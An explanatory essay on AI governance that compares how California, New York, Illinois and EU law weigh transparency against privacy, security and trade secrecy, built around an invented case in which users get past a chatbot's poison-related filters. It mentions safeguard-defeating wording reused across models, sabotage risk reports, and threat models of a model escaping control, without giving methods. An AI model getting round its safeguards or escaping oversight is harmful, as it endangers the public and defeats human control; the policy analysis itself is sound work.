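# How AI governance resolves conflicts between transparency, privacy and security

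## What the three demands are and why they collide

AI governance is the set of laws, voluntary commitments and company policies that direct how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns information. Legislators and researchers ask AI companies to disclose what they build and how they test it. Customers expect the same companies to protect what they type into a chatbot. Governments and the companies' own security staff want to keep dangerous or exploitable details from attackers. These demands for transparency, privacy and security can all apply to the same document.

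In an invented case, a company's engineers discover that people can get round the filters that stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a poison. They write an internal report containing the filters' failure rate, an explanation of how the filters work, the wording that defeats them, and forty real conversations as evidence. A few of the forty users meant harm. The others included a novelist, a toxicology student and a parent whose child had swallowed something.

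Journalists, legislators and outside researchers would want to read this report because it bears on whether the product is safe. The users would want the company to leave out their conversations, or at least remove anything that identifies them. The security team would want to keep the wording that got past the filters inside the company until engineers fix them, and perhaps for longer.

Developers face a version of this problem whenever they report on misuse of their models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic published case studies and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It picked the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical, so they show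 what serious misuse looks like but not how common it is.

### The three demands and whom they serve

Transparency means making information about an AI system, its risks or its oversight available to people outside the organisation that holds it. It mainly benefits people who would otherwise have to take the company's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harm from a technology. Governments also need the information to buy AI systems and to write and enforce rules for them. The report treats transparency as a means to accountability, and often an insufficient one. This helps in a dispute because the parties can ask what a disclosure is for and whether a smaller one would do.

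Privacy is the claim of identifiable people to control who sees and uses information about them. Users have this claim, and so do people who never used the product, such as a spouse whom a user describes in a conversation. A company that wants to keep its own affairs confidential relies on trade secrecy, because it has no privacy in this sense. The usual way to protect privacy is de-identification, which means removing names and other details that link a record to a person. In the invented case, the company could easily delete the parent's name but would have more trouble disguising the accident if a local newspaper had covered it.

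Security means protection against attackers, thieves and misuse, including national security where a law names it. It benefits the developer and the people an attacker would hurt, many of whom will not be customers. Security measures often protect privacy too, since a thief who copies stored conversations violates both. Disclosure can also improve security. Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers have taken wording that defeats one language model's safeguards and reused it against many others, so other developers have good reason to want a warning.

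The demands usually attach to parts of a document. In the invented report they fall roughly like this:

| Part of the report | Who has reason to want it | Who has reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| How often the filters fail | Public, customers, regulators | Company management, out of embarrassment |
| How the filters work | Researchers, regulators | Security team; management, because competitors could copy the design |
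| The wording that defeats them | Other developers, anyone testing the repair | Security team; potential victims of misuse |
| The forty conversations | Anyone checking the evidence | The users and the people they mention |

Embarrassment is in the table because it influences what companies release, although it falls under neither privacy nor security.

### The material in dispute

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the material over which people argue. (Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one.)

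Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Bommasani and colleagues associate open models with benefits to science, competition and privacy, but also with a greater risk of misuse. They warn against confusing openness with transparency, since a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it built the model.

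A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai, promised to publish one under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government's press release, each framework would cover how the company measures risks, when it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that threshold.

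In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risk from its current models is. The report has to present evidence, which is harder to publish than the promises that mostly make up a safety framework. Developers can redact a report, which means removing specific passages before wider release. In Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, one entry in the contents list reads only "Appendix redacted". Risk reports can also be frank. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

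User conversations, also called user logs, are stored records of what people typed to an AI system and what it answered. Developers read some of them to detect misuse, but others, including governments and police, also want access. Anthropic publishes figures on such requests in its Transparency Hub, which describes requests for the content of conversations, for other account records and for emergency disclosure.

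### Trade secrecy as a fourth interest

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secrecy comes up in nearly every dispute over AI disclosure because the developer normally holds the document and proposes the first cuts. The facts outsiders need to judge a risk, such as how much computing power went into a model or how a monitoring system works, are also often facts a competitor would pay for. Publication also destroys a secret permanently, so a company's lawyers have reason to object early and broadly.

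Companies often present the commercial argument as one about security or safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

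That phrase could refer to a trade-secret concern, that a faster competitor takes business from Anthropic, or to a safety concern, that a faster competitor might reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has adequate safeguards for them. The safety concern is serious, but it falls outside security as defined above because it involves no attacker, thief or misuser. Anthropic may well hold both concerns sincerely, but an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular cut because the passage is missing.

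A rough test of whether an objection to publication concerns security or trade secrecy is to ask who would use the information, and for what. The objection concerns security if the likely reader is a criminal looking for a way past the filters, and trade secrecy if it is a rival engineer building a better product. Some passages, such as a description of how a filter works, are hard to classify this way. Anthropic drew the same distinction in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, like compute or training information, is commercially sensitive.

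*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that sceptics of AI transparency tend to cite trade secrets, data privacy, system security and national security together. This makes it easy to switch from one justification to another. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that prevailing narratives make algorithmic secrecy look "both commercially rational and ethically defensible", and private control over AI infrastructure look inevitable. That may be a fair account of the industry's rhetoric, but it doesn't show whether any particular redaction is honest.

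### How often the demands conflict

The California Report is the fullest attempt to work out how much of this conflict is real. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, and a group of academics published it in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues list five interests that people set against transparency:

- **Privacy**: disclosure may reveal personal information.
- **Security**: disclosure may reveal vulnerabilities.
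- **Intellectual property and trade secrets**: disclosure may cost a company its competitive advantage.
- **Expression**: a duty to report may compel speech, which in the United States raises a constitutional question.
- **Innovation**: a duty to report may delay progress.

The paper argues that most of these objections are weaker than they look. On privacy, it argues that the vast majority of the information people want about models contains no personal data, except for disclosures about a company's internal training data or detailed usage data. On security, it recommends publishing general descriptions of risks and handling specific vulnerabilities carefully, with advance notice to whoever can repair them. It also rejects the idea that obscurity alone will protect AI systems. On trade secrets, it notes that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that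 it can give the rest to a government with good information security. Mandates to disclose plain facts are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than mandates to disclose opinions. On innovation, companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

From this they conclude that the industry is not "at the Pareto frontier", an economist's term for the point where getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. They think companies could be considerably more transparent with little or no harm to the other interests.

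The claim about privacy is convincing for most of the proposed disclosures, which include how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release and where people use them. A developer can describe a safeguard, or count its users in each industry, without naming anybody. The paper also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they made public. The average score was 32% for the sources of training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for effects after release. These low scores suggest that developers could disclose much more, though they do not prove that doing so would have few drawbacks.

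There are two reasons to be less optimistic about the hard cases. First, the invented report contains exactly the kind of detailed usage data that the exception covers, so privacy may seldom obstruct transparency but still obstruct it completely when the evidence consists of conversations. Second, METR's experience at Anthropic fits poorly with the relaxed view of trade secrets, because Anthropic was unwilling to publish much of the evidence that was most informative about the risk. It is probably easiest to increase transparency without sacrificing privacy or security when disclosing basic facts about existing models, and likely harder when disclosing how a company will build its next one.

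### Three ways to settle a conflict

A rule can rank one demand above another, weigh the demands case by case, or give different audiences different amounts of the same information.

**Ranking** the demands fixes the outcome in advance. If privacy ranks above transparency, the company in the invented case withholds all forty conversations, even one in which a user warned it about the flaw. If security ranks above transparency, the company withholds the successful wording, however much researchers could learn from it. Ranking is quick and predictable, and statutes use it, though they differ on which demand comes first. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on how an issue is classified. A developer that persuades a regulator to treat the design of its filters as a security matter can keep the design secret without anyone considering how much the public needed to know.

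**Weighing** requires a balancing test, which compares the interest in disclosure with the interest in secrecy in each case. A reviewer would read the forty conversations and ask what each one adds, how easily a reader could identify the user, and whether a paraphrase would serve. The reviewer might include the student's conversation but not the parent's. This produces more sensible results than a ranking does, provided that the reviewer is impartial, but the reviewer often works for the developer.

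**Splitting the audience** is known as tiered disclosure. The public would learn how often the filters fail and, in general terms, why. Other developers would receive the wording in confidence. Regulators and outside evaluators (independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its risk claims) would read de-identified conversations, and a court might see the originals. Anthropic did something similar with its August 2026 Risk Report, giving the evaluator METR a private version and the public a redacted one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers without access to the private version could at least learn that METR had doubts.

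However, tiered disclosure creates new targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses.

Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could verify. A reader with privileged access can therefore offer the public only a judgement, and a field cannot develop safety standards from judgements whose basis it never sees. Her objection has less force for simple questions, such as whether the engineers repaired the filters, but is strong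 where experts disagree about what the evidence means. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Many real rules combine these methods. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, obliges companies to be publicly transparent except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree" disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. The exception is ambiguous. If the proportionality condition applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk justifies withholding information, which ranks avoiding risk above transparency. If it applies to both, companies must also weigh risk against the benefit to society.

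Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its Claude Opus 4.6 model follows the stricter reading. The company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, without mentioning any offsetting benefit. It also removed commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. Internal reviewers could read the redacted passages, and Anthropic promised the same access to some external reviewers. It planned to ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. Neither this policy nor paragraph VII mentions privacy as a reason to withhold anything, so the forty users in the invented case would have to rely on the law for protection.

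## Finding out which demand the law puts first

Few AI laws explicitly rank transparency, privacy and security. Readers must infer the ranking from what a developer has to disclose and to whom, what it may withhold, and who outside the company can see the withheld information. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and all three use nearly identical wording to let developers withhold information. In the European Union, more information goes to regulators in confidence. EU data protection law also gives individuals a right to an explanation, which a company cannot refuse merely by claiming a trade secret.

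### California's redaction clause

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

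The act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers owe three main disclosures:

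- Large frontier developers publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers this contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
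- Large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office.

The redaction clause lets a developer redact the published documents where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey another state or federal law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

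The word "necessary" rules out redactions that merely spare the developer embarrassment, but it does not require the developer to consider how much the public would gain from a passage. The developer may cut even the most important passage in the document if publishing it would destroy a trade secret. The law therefore ranks trade secrecy and security above transparency. The Seoul commitments are more demanding on this point, at least on paper, because they require companies to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society.

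SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so courts would presumably apply California's general trade-secret law in a dispute. A developer could hardly claim secrecy for a testing method it had already described at a conference.

Because developers must describe each redaction, readers have something to challenge. A contents entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", like the one in Anthropic's Risk Report, would not meet this duty alone, although an explanation elsewhere in the document might. But a developer may give a vaguer description if, for example, disclosing that it removed a paragraph on how its filters handle very long prompts could show an attacker where to start. Readers then have to trust the developer about both what it removed and why the description is vague.

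The developer decides what to redact, and the clause doesn't appoint anyone to review that decision or give any agency a routine right to read the unredacted text. The Attorney General can sue, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation according to Future of Privacy Forum, and could presumably demand the retained text during an investigation. But it is hard to know when to investigate, because the best evidence of a bad redaction is usually the redacted passage.

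A developer can also avoid redaction by writing less. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that legislators dropped requirements for testing disclosure and annual independent audits when they wrote SB 53 as a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The remaining constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A summary that reported very little probably would not break that ban, although one that reported only the tests a model passed might well do so.

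SB 53 does not list privacy among its grounds for redaction, so a developer that wants to protect its users' privacy must rely on the provision about complying with other laws. The omission is less of a concern because SB 53 does not require companies to publish conversations.

### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions, and the second took a useful power away from the state. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the amendment was signed in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

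Under the first version, preserved in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a developer would have had to publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", on grounds including trade secrets, public safety, and employee or customer privacy. On request, the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could have read the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers could therefore have withheld trade secrets from competitors and the public, but not from the state.

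The same version required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's redaction clause almost word for word. It no longer lists customer privacy as a separate ground for redaction, and it removes the state's right to see the nearly complete protocol. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies must keep the original text for only five years, so they might lawfully discard it while the model is still running.

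The loss of access is probably the most important of these changes, because a state that sees only the public, redacted document will struggle to judge whether the redactions were necessary. The lack of a privacy ground for redaction will affect few cases, since a safety framework rarely needs to contain personal data.

New York may recover some of what was lost through regulation. The amended law sets up a new office in the Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including that developers send it their safety frameworks. The provision doesn't specify whether those copies would have to be unredacted. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York's wording should make a vague framework harder to defend.

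None of this has been tested in a dispute, since the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17. The new office has opened registration for large developers.

### Who sees the Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adopts California's redaction clause and adds an auditor who can read the redacted text. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York.

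The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor with access to people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

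The audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including the redaction clause, so the auditor can presumably check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the published justification was accurate. The California and New York laws do not assign this task to anyone.

The rules for the auditor's report are less satisfactory, because a private firm that the developer chose and pays can see more than the state can. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* confirms. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions.

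Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain unredacted audit reports sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, because they exempted any it holds from the freedom-of-information law. The act does not explain how the state would get them.

This arrangement lets the developer redact a report that may criticise its redactions. The developer would struggle to claim that the finding itself is a trade secret. It could more easily justify removing the auditor's reasons, since a good explanation of why a passage should have been public may have to describe the passage. An auditor who foresees this can put the finding and the sensitive reasoning in separate sentences, so that the developer has no excuse to remove both.

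The audit's scope is also limited. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

### Confidential disclosure in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires different information for different audiences. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes separate duties to authorities, to companies that build a model into their own products, and to the public, which receives a summary of the training content. Sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. The American state laws also allow confidential disclosure, but the EU relies on it much more.

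*Article 78* of the act requires confidentiality from the European Commission, the national authorities that police products, the bodies that certify them, and anyone else involved in applying the act. They must protect the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The article also protects the act's enforcement, "in particular for the purposes of inspections, investigations or audits", along with public and national security. It covers the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings and of classified information too, as *Recital 167* in the act's explanatory preamble confirms.

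The EU rules make an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. They therefore contain a limited public-interest override, which the American redaction clauses lack.

Article 78 governs what officials do with information after they receive it. It gives a developer no general right to refuse a request on grounds of confidentiality. However, authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

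A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours companies, because regulators must meet a high and undefined standard of strict necessity while a company can obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The objection to the undefined standard is fair, since a regulator often cannot know which documents are necessary until it has read them. The claim about obstruction seems overstated for general-purpose models, at least on the text of the act, because the Commission can demand documents from their developers and fine a company that refuses. A company could still cause delay by disputing how much of a request was strictly necessary.

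The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, applies the division by audience. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the act classifies as posing systemic risk.

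A signatory writes a Model Report explaining how it assessed and reduced the risks of a particular model. It gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it puts the model on the market. In that copy, it may redact only what national security law requires. It may not withhold trade secrets from the AI Office, because Article 78 obliges the office to keep them confidential.

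The public has a much weaker claim. The signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even then, it may remove anything that would undermine its safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The signatory first decides whether publication is necessary, but the AI Office has the full reports and can disagree.

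The EU and California take nearly opposite approaches. California entitles the public to the framework, with redactions, but the state has no routine access to the redacted material. The EU's regulator gets almost everything, while the public may get a summary or nothing. The difference is smaller in practice for a large developer active in both places, because SB 53 requires it to publish its framework whatever it decides under the Code. Europeans outside the AI Office still don't get the detailed Model Report.

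### One person's right to an explanation

The rules discussed so far concern information about models in general, but a person harmed by an automated decision usually wants to know why that decision went against them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but companies have often answered that the logic is a trade secret.

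The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with that answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and an Austrian court later held that its explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, another court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what explanation Dun & Bradstreet owed CK.

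The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. This makes many conflicts with trade secrecy easier to settle, since a company can often say that one missed payment changed the result without revealing how it weights every factor.

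Where a conflict remains, the Court requires a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's protected data, to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not permit a rule that fixes the result in advance.

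This is a true balancing test, and the company does not conduct it. Claiming secrecy also has a drawback for the company, which must show the material to an official who may reject the claim. Under the American redaction clauses, the developer can instead act on its own claim, and an official becomes involved only after finding grounds to investigate.

The ruling also covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The toxicology student in the invented case might qualify if the company's filters had automatically closed an account the student needed for work, but probably not if they had refused a single answer. Each person also learns only about their own decision, so a hundred people could each get an explanation of their refusal and still not discover that the system treats one neighbourhood worse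 than another.

The case also did not involve attackers. If the company objected that explaining the account closure would teach people how to evade the filters, the Court's procedure for trade secrets would not directly settle that security objection. The answer could depend on national law, because the GDPR allows legislators to restrict the right of access for purposes such as public security and crime prevention.

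### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Finding out whether a system treats a group unfairly requires data about the group. A developer that wants to know whether its recruitment software rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnic origins. The GDPR prohibits processing such data, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters, unless one of its exceptions applies.

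In its original form, Article 10(5) of the AI Act also allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It had to limit reuse, apply strong security, control and document who had access, and record its reasons. It also had to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period ended, whichever came first.

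The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but legislators kept the stricter wording. Each organisation that uses the permission must still explain why less intrusive data would not work.

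The law relaxes privacy protection here under certain conditions, but this does little directly for transparency. The permission does not cover passing the sensitive data to other parties, so an outside auditor who wanted to rerun the bias test on the same records would probably need another legal basis. The provider learns whether its system discriminates, while everyone else has to rely on its account of the results. The restriction does protect the people in the dataset, because each additional copy of their medical or ethnic data could be stolen.

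### Whether these laws put transparency first

Commentators often describe the new laws as transparency laws, which is accurate about the tool legislators chose but doesn't establish whether transparency prevails in a conflict. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

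| Law | Default | Grounds for withholding | Who decides | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish framework and transparency report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Developer | Attorney General, by investigating or suing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with a framework "in detail" | As in California | Developer | Attorney General; the new office may add reporting rules |
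| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, plus a published audit report | As in California | Developer | Auditor, from unredacted documents; Attorney General, by suing |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Full Model Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | From the AI Office: national security law only. From the public: safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | Developer, for the public version | AI Office, from the full report |
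| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Explain an automated decision to the person affected | Trade secrets, other people's data | Authority or court, by weighing | Authority or court, from the disputed information |

The three state laws put transparency first by default. A developer must publish unless it has a reason listed in the law for not doing so, and it must give that reason. If the reason is valid, the developer can withhold the information without any weighing of secrecy against transparency. The EU's Code does not make publication the default. Only the GDPR allows disclosure to override a valid trade secret in an individual case, and it does so for the person concerned, as part of protecting that person's data.

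Defenders of the state laws can reply that they never meant the laws to rely on publication alone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. But the act provides little verification of redactions, because California's officials can investigate but do not routinely receive the withheld text. The report also acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

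There is a reasonable case for putting secrecy ahead of public disclosure, because a judge who wrongly orders the release of a method for defeating safeguards cannot take it back. The case for withholding documents from a regulator that can keep them secret is much weaker. New York's first version and the EU's Code both gave officials nearly complete documents without giving them to competitors or attackers. The main risk of such access is that someone steals the documents from the regulator. That is a reason to spend money on the regulator's security and perhaps to let officials read the most dangerous passages only at the developer's offices.

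Suppose the company with the faulty poison filters is a large frontier developer whose risk assessment covers chemical weapons. In California it would have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, and it would run a legal risk if it praised the filters without saying how often they fail. It could redact the filters' design as a trade secret, and the wording that gets past them to protect public safety. In Illinois an auditor could read the redacted parts of its published framework, and ask for the internal report if the audit required it. If the company had signed the EU's Code, the AI Office would receive its full account of the filters and their weaknesses.

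None of these rules would require the company to publish the forty conversations. Under the GDPR, the parent could ask for a copy of their own conversation but would have no right to see the other thirty-nine.

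## Estimating whether disclosure helps attackers more than overseers

The American redaction clauses let a developer withhold information when necessary to protect cybersecurity or public safety, but they give no test for whether a passage is dangerous. Anyone who calls information too dangerous to publish is predicting that attackers would gain more from it than the regulators, researchers and engineers working against them. Cryptographers have argued about such predictions since the nineteenth century and have mostly come to distrust secrecy. Their reasons apply only partly to AI, because they depend on defenders being able to fix the flaws that disclosure reveals.

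### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against obscurity

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published design rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can change. An army that loses a key can pick a new one the same day, but an army that relied on a secret design may have to replace all its equipment if the design leaks. The principle therefore allows secrets only if they are small and easy to change.

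Security through obscurity means protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues against depending on this, though it concedes that an attacker who must first work out a system's design has a harder job. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, so a determined attacker may still find it. Secrecy also keeps out honest researchers who would have reported the flaw, and it makes the owner feel safer than it should.

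Until recently this argument rested mainly on experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, derive it from a model of how hackers choose their targets. In the model, some hackers report the flaws they find and others exploit them, and the exploiters tend to gain more from each find. Examining a closed system takes time and effort, while examining an open one takes none. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first is their weight, which rises with skill, divided by the total weight of everyone examining the same system. For example, a hacker with twice the weight of their only rival has a two-in-three chance of finding it first.

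Few hackers will bother to examine a closed system unless they expect a large reward, and those who do are disproportionately criminals. Park and Park prove that, once enough hackers are looking, a closed system's flaw is more likely than an open system's to be found first by someone who will exploit it.

The proof covers events only up to the discovery of a flaw, so it assumes that owners fix the flaws honest hackers report. It also requires at least some honest hackers for whom examining an open system costs nothing. Because it compares whole systems, it supports letting researchers study the invented company's poison filters but doesn't settle whether to publish wording that already defeats them.

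### How far the argument carries over to AI

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* recommends that AI developers adopt several practices from computer security. These include writing a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should withstand and those it does not address. The paper argues that AI research has paid less attention to the second list. It also recommends inviting outsiders to look for flaws and releasing their findings in stages, starting with whoever can fix the flaws. Finally, it argues that the public needs institutions to check AI systems on its behalf, since most people can neither evaluate these systems nor avoid them.

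Its case study concerns privacy. Organisations once published census data, Netflix viewing histories and student records, believing that removing names made them anonymous. Researchers showed that they could identify people in datasets like these and published their methods. This openness made organisations more careful about later releases, but nobody could withdraw the records that were already public.

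The paper also acknowledges that many AI systems rely on a numerical measure that people can game once they know it, a problem with no good parallel in security research. This matters a great deal for safeguards, because a filter may work less well once everyone knows the score at which it blocks an answer, whereas a good cipher works equally well after everyone has read its design. However, keeping the measure secret also prevents outsiders from fully analysing the system.

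Some experimental evidence suggests that even a small disclosure, such as whether a model has defences, can help attackers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attacks that alter an image slightly so that an AI model misidentifies it. The attackers cannot see the target model, so they practise on a substitute. Across nine attacks and 181 models, they generally did better when the substitute and the target either both had defences against such alterations or both lacked them.

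The researchers then calculated what would happen if the defender revealed only whether its model had defences. This helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, reducing the model's accuracy by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. These losses are small, although the defender also disclosed about as little as possible.

The result is weaker evidence against transparency than it first appears. Secrecy helped because it let the defender be unpredictable. Against one attack, the defender's best strategy was to use an undefended model about 22% of the time. In the transparent version of the game, Fenaux and colleagues required the defender to commit to one type of model and announce it. A defender could instead follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the 22% figure and keeping only each individual choice secret, as the key. In a game like this one, where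 one side's gain is the other's loss, a standard theorem implies that publishing the percentage would not leave the defender worse off.

### When defenders cannot use what they learn

The best-known argument for more caution came out of a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy doesn't work as a defense. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

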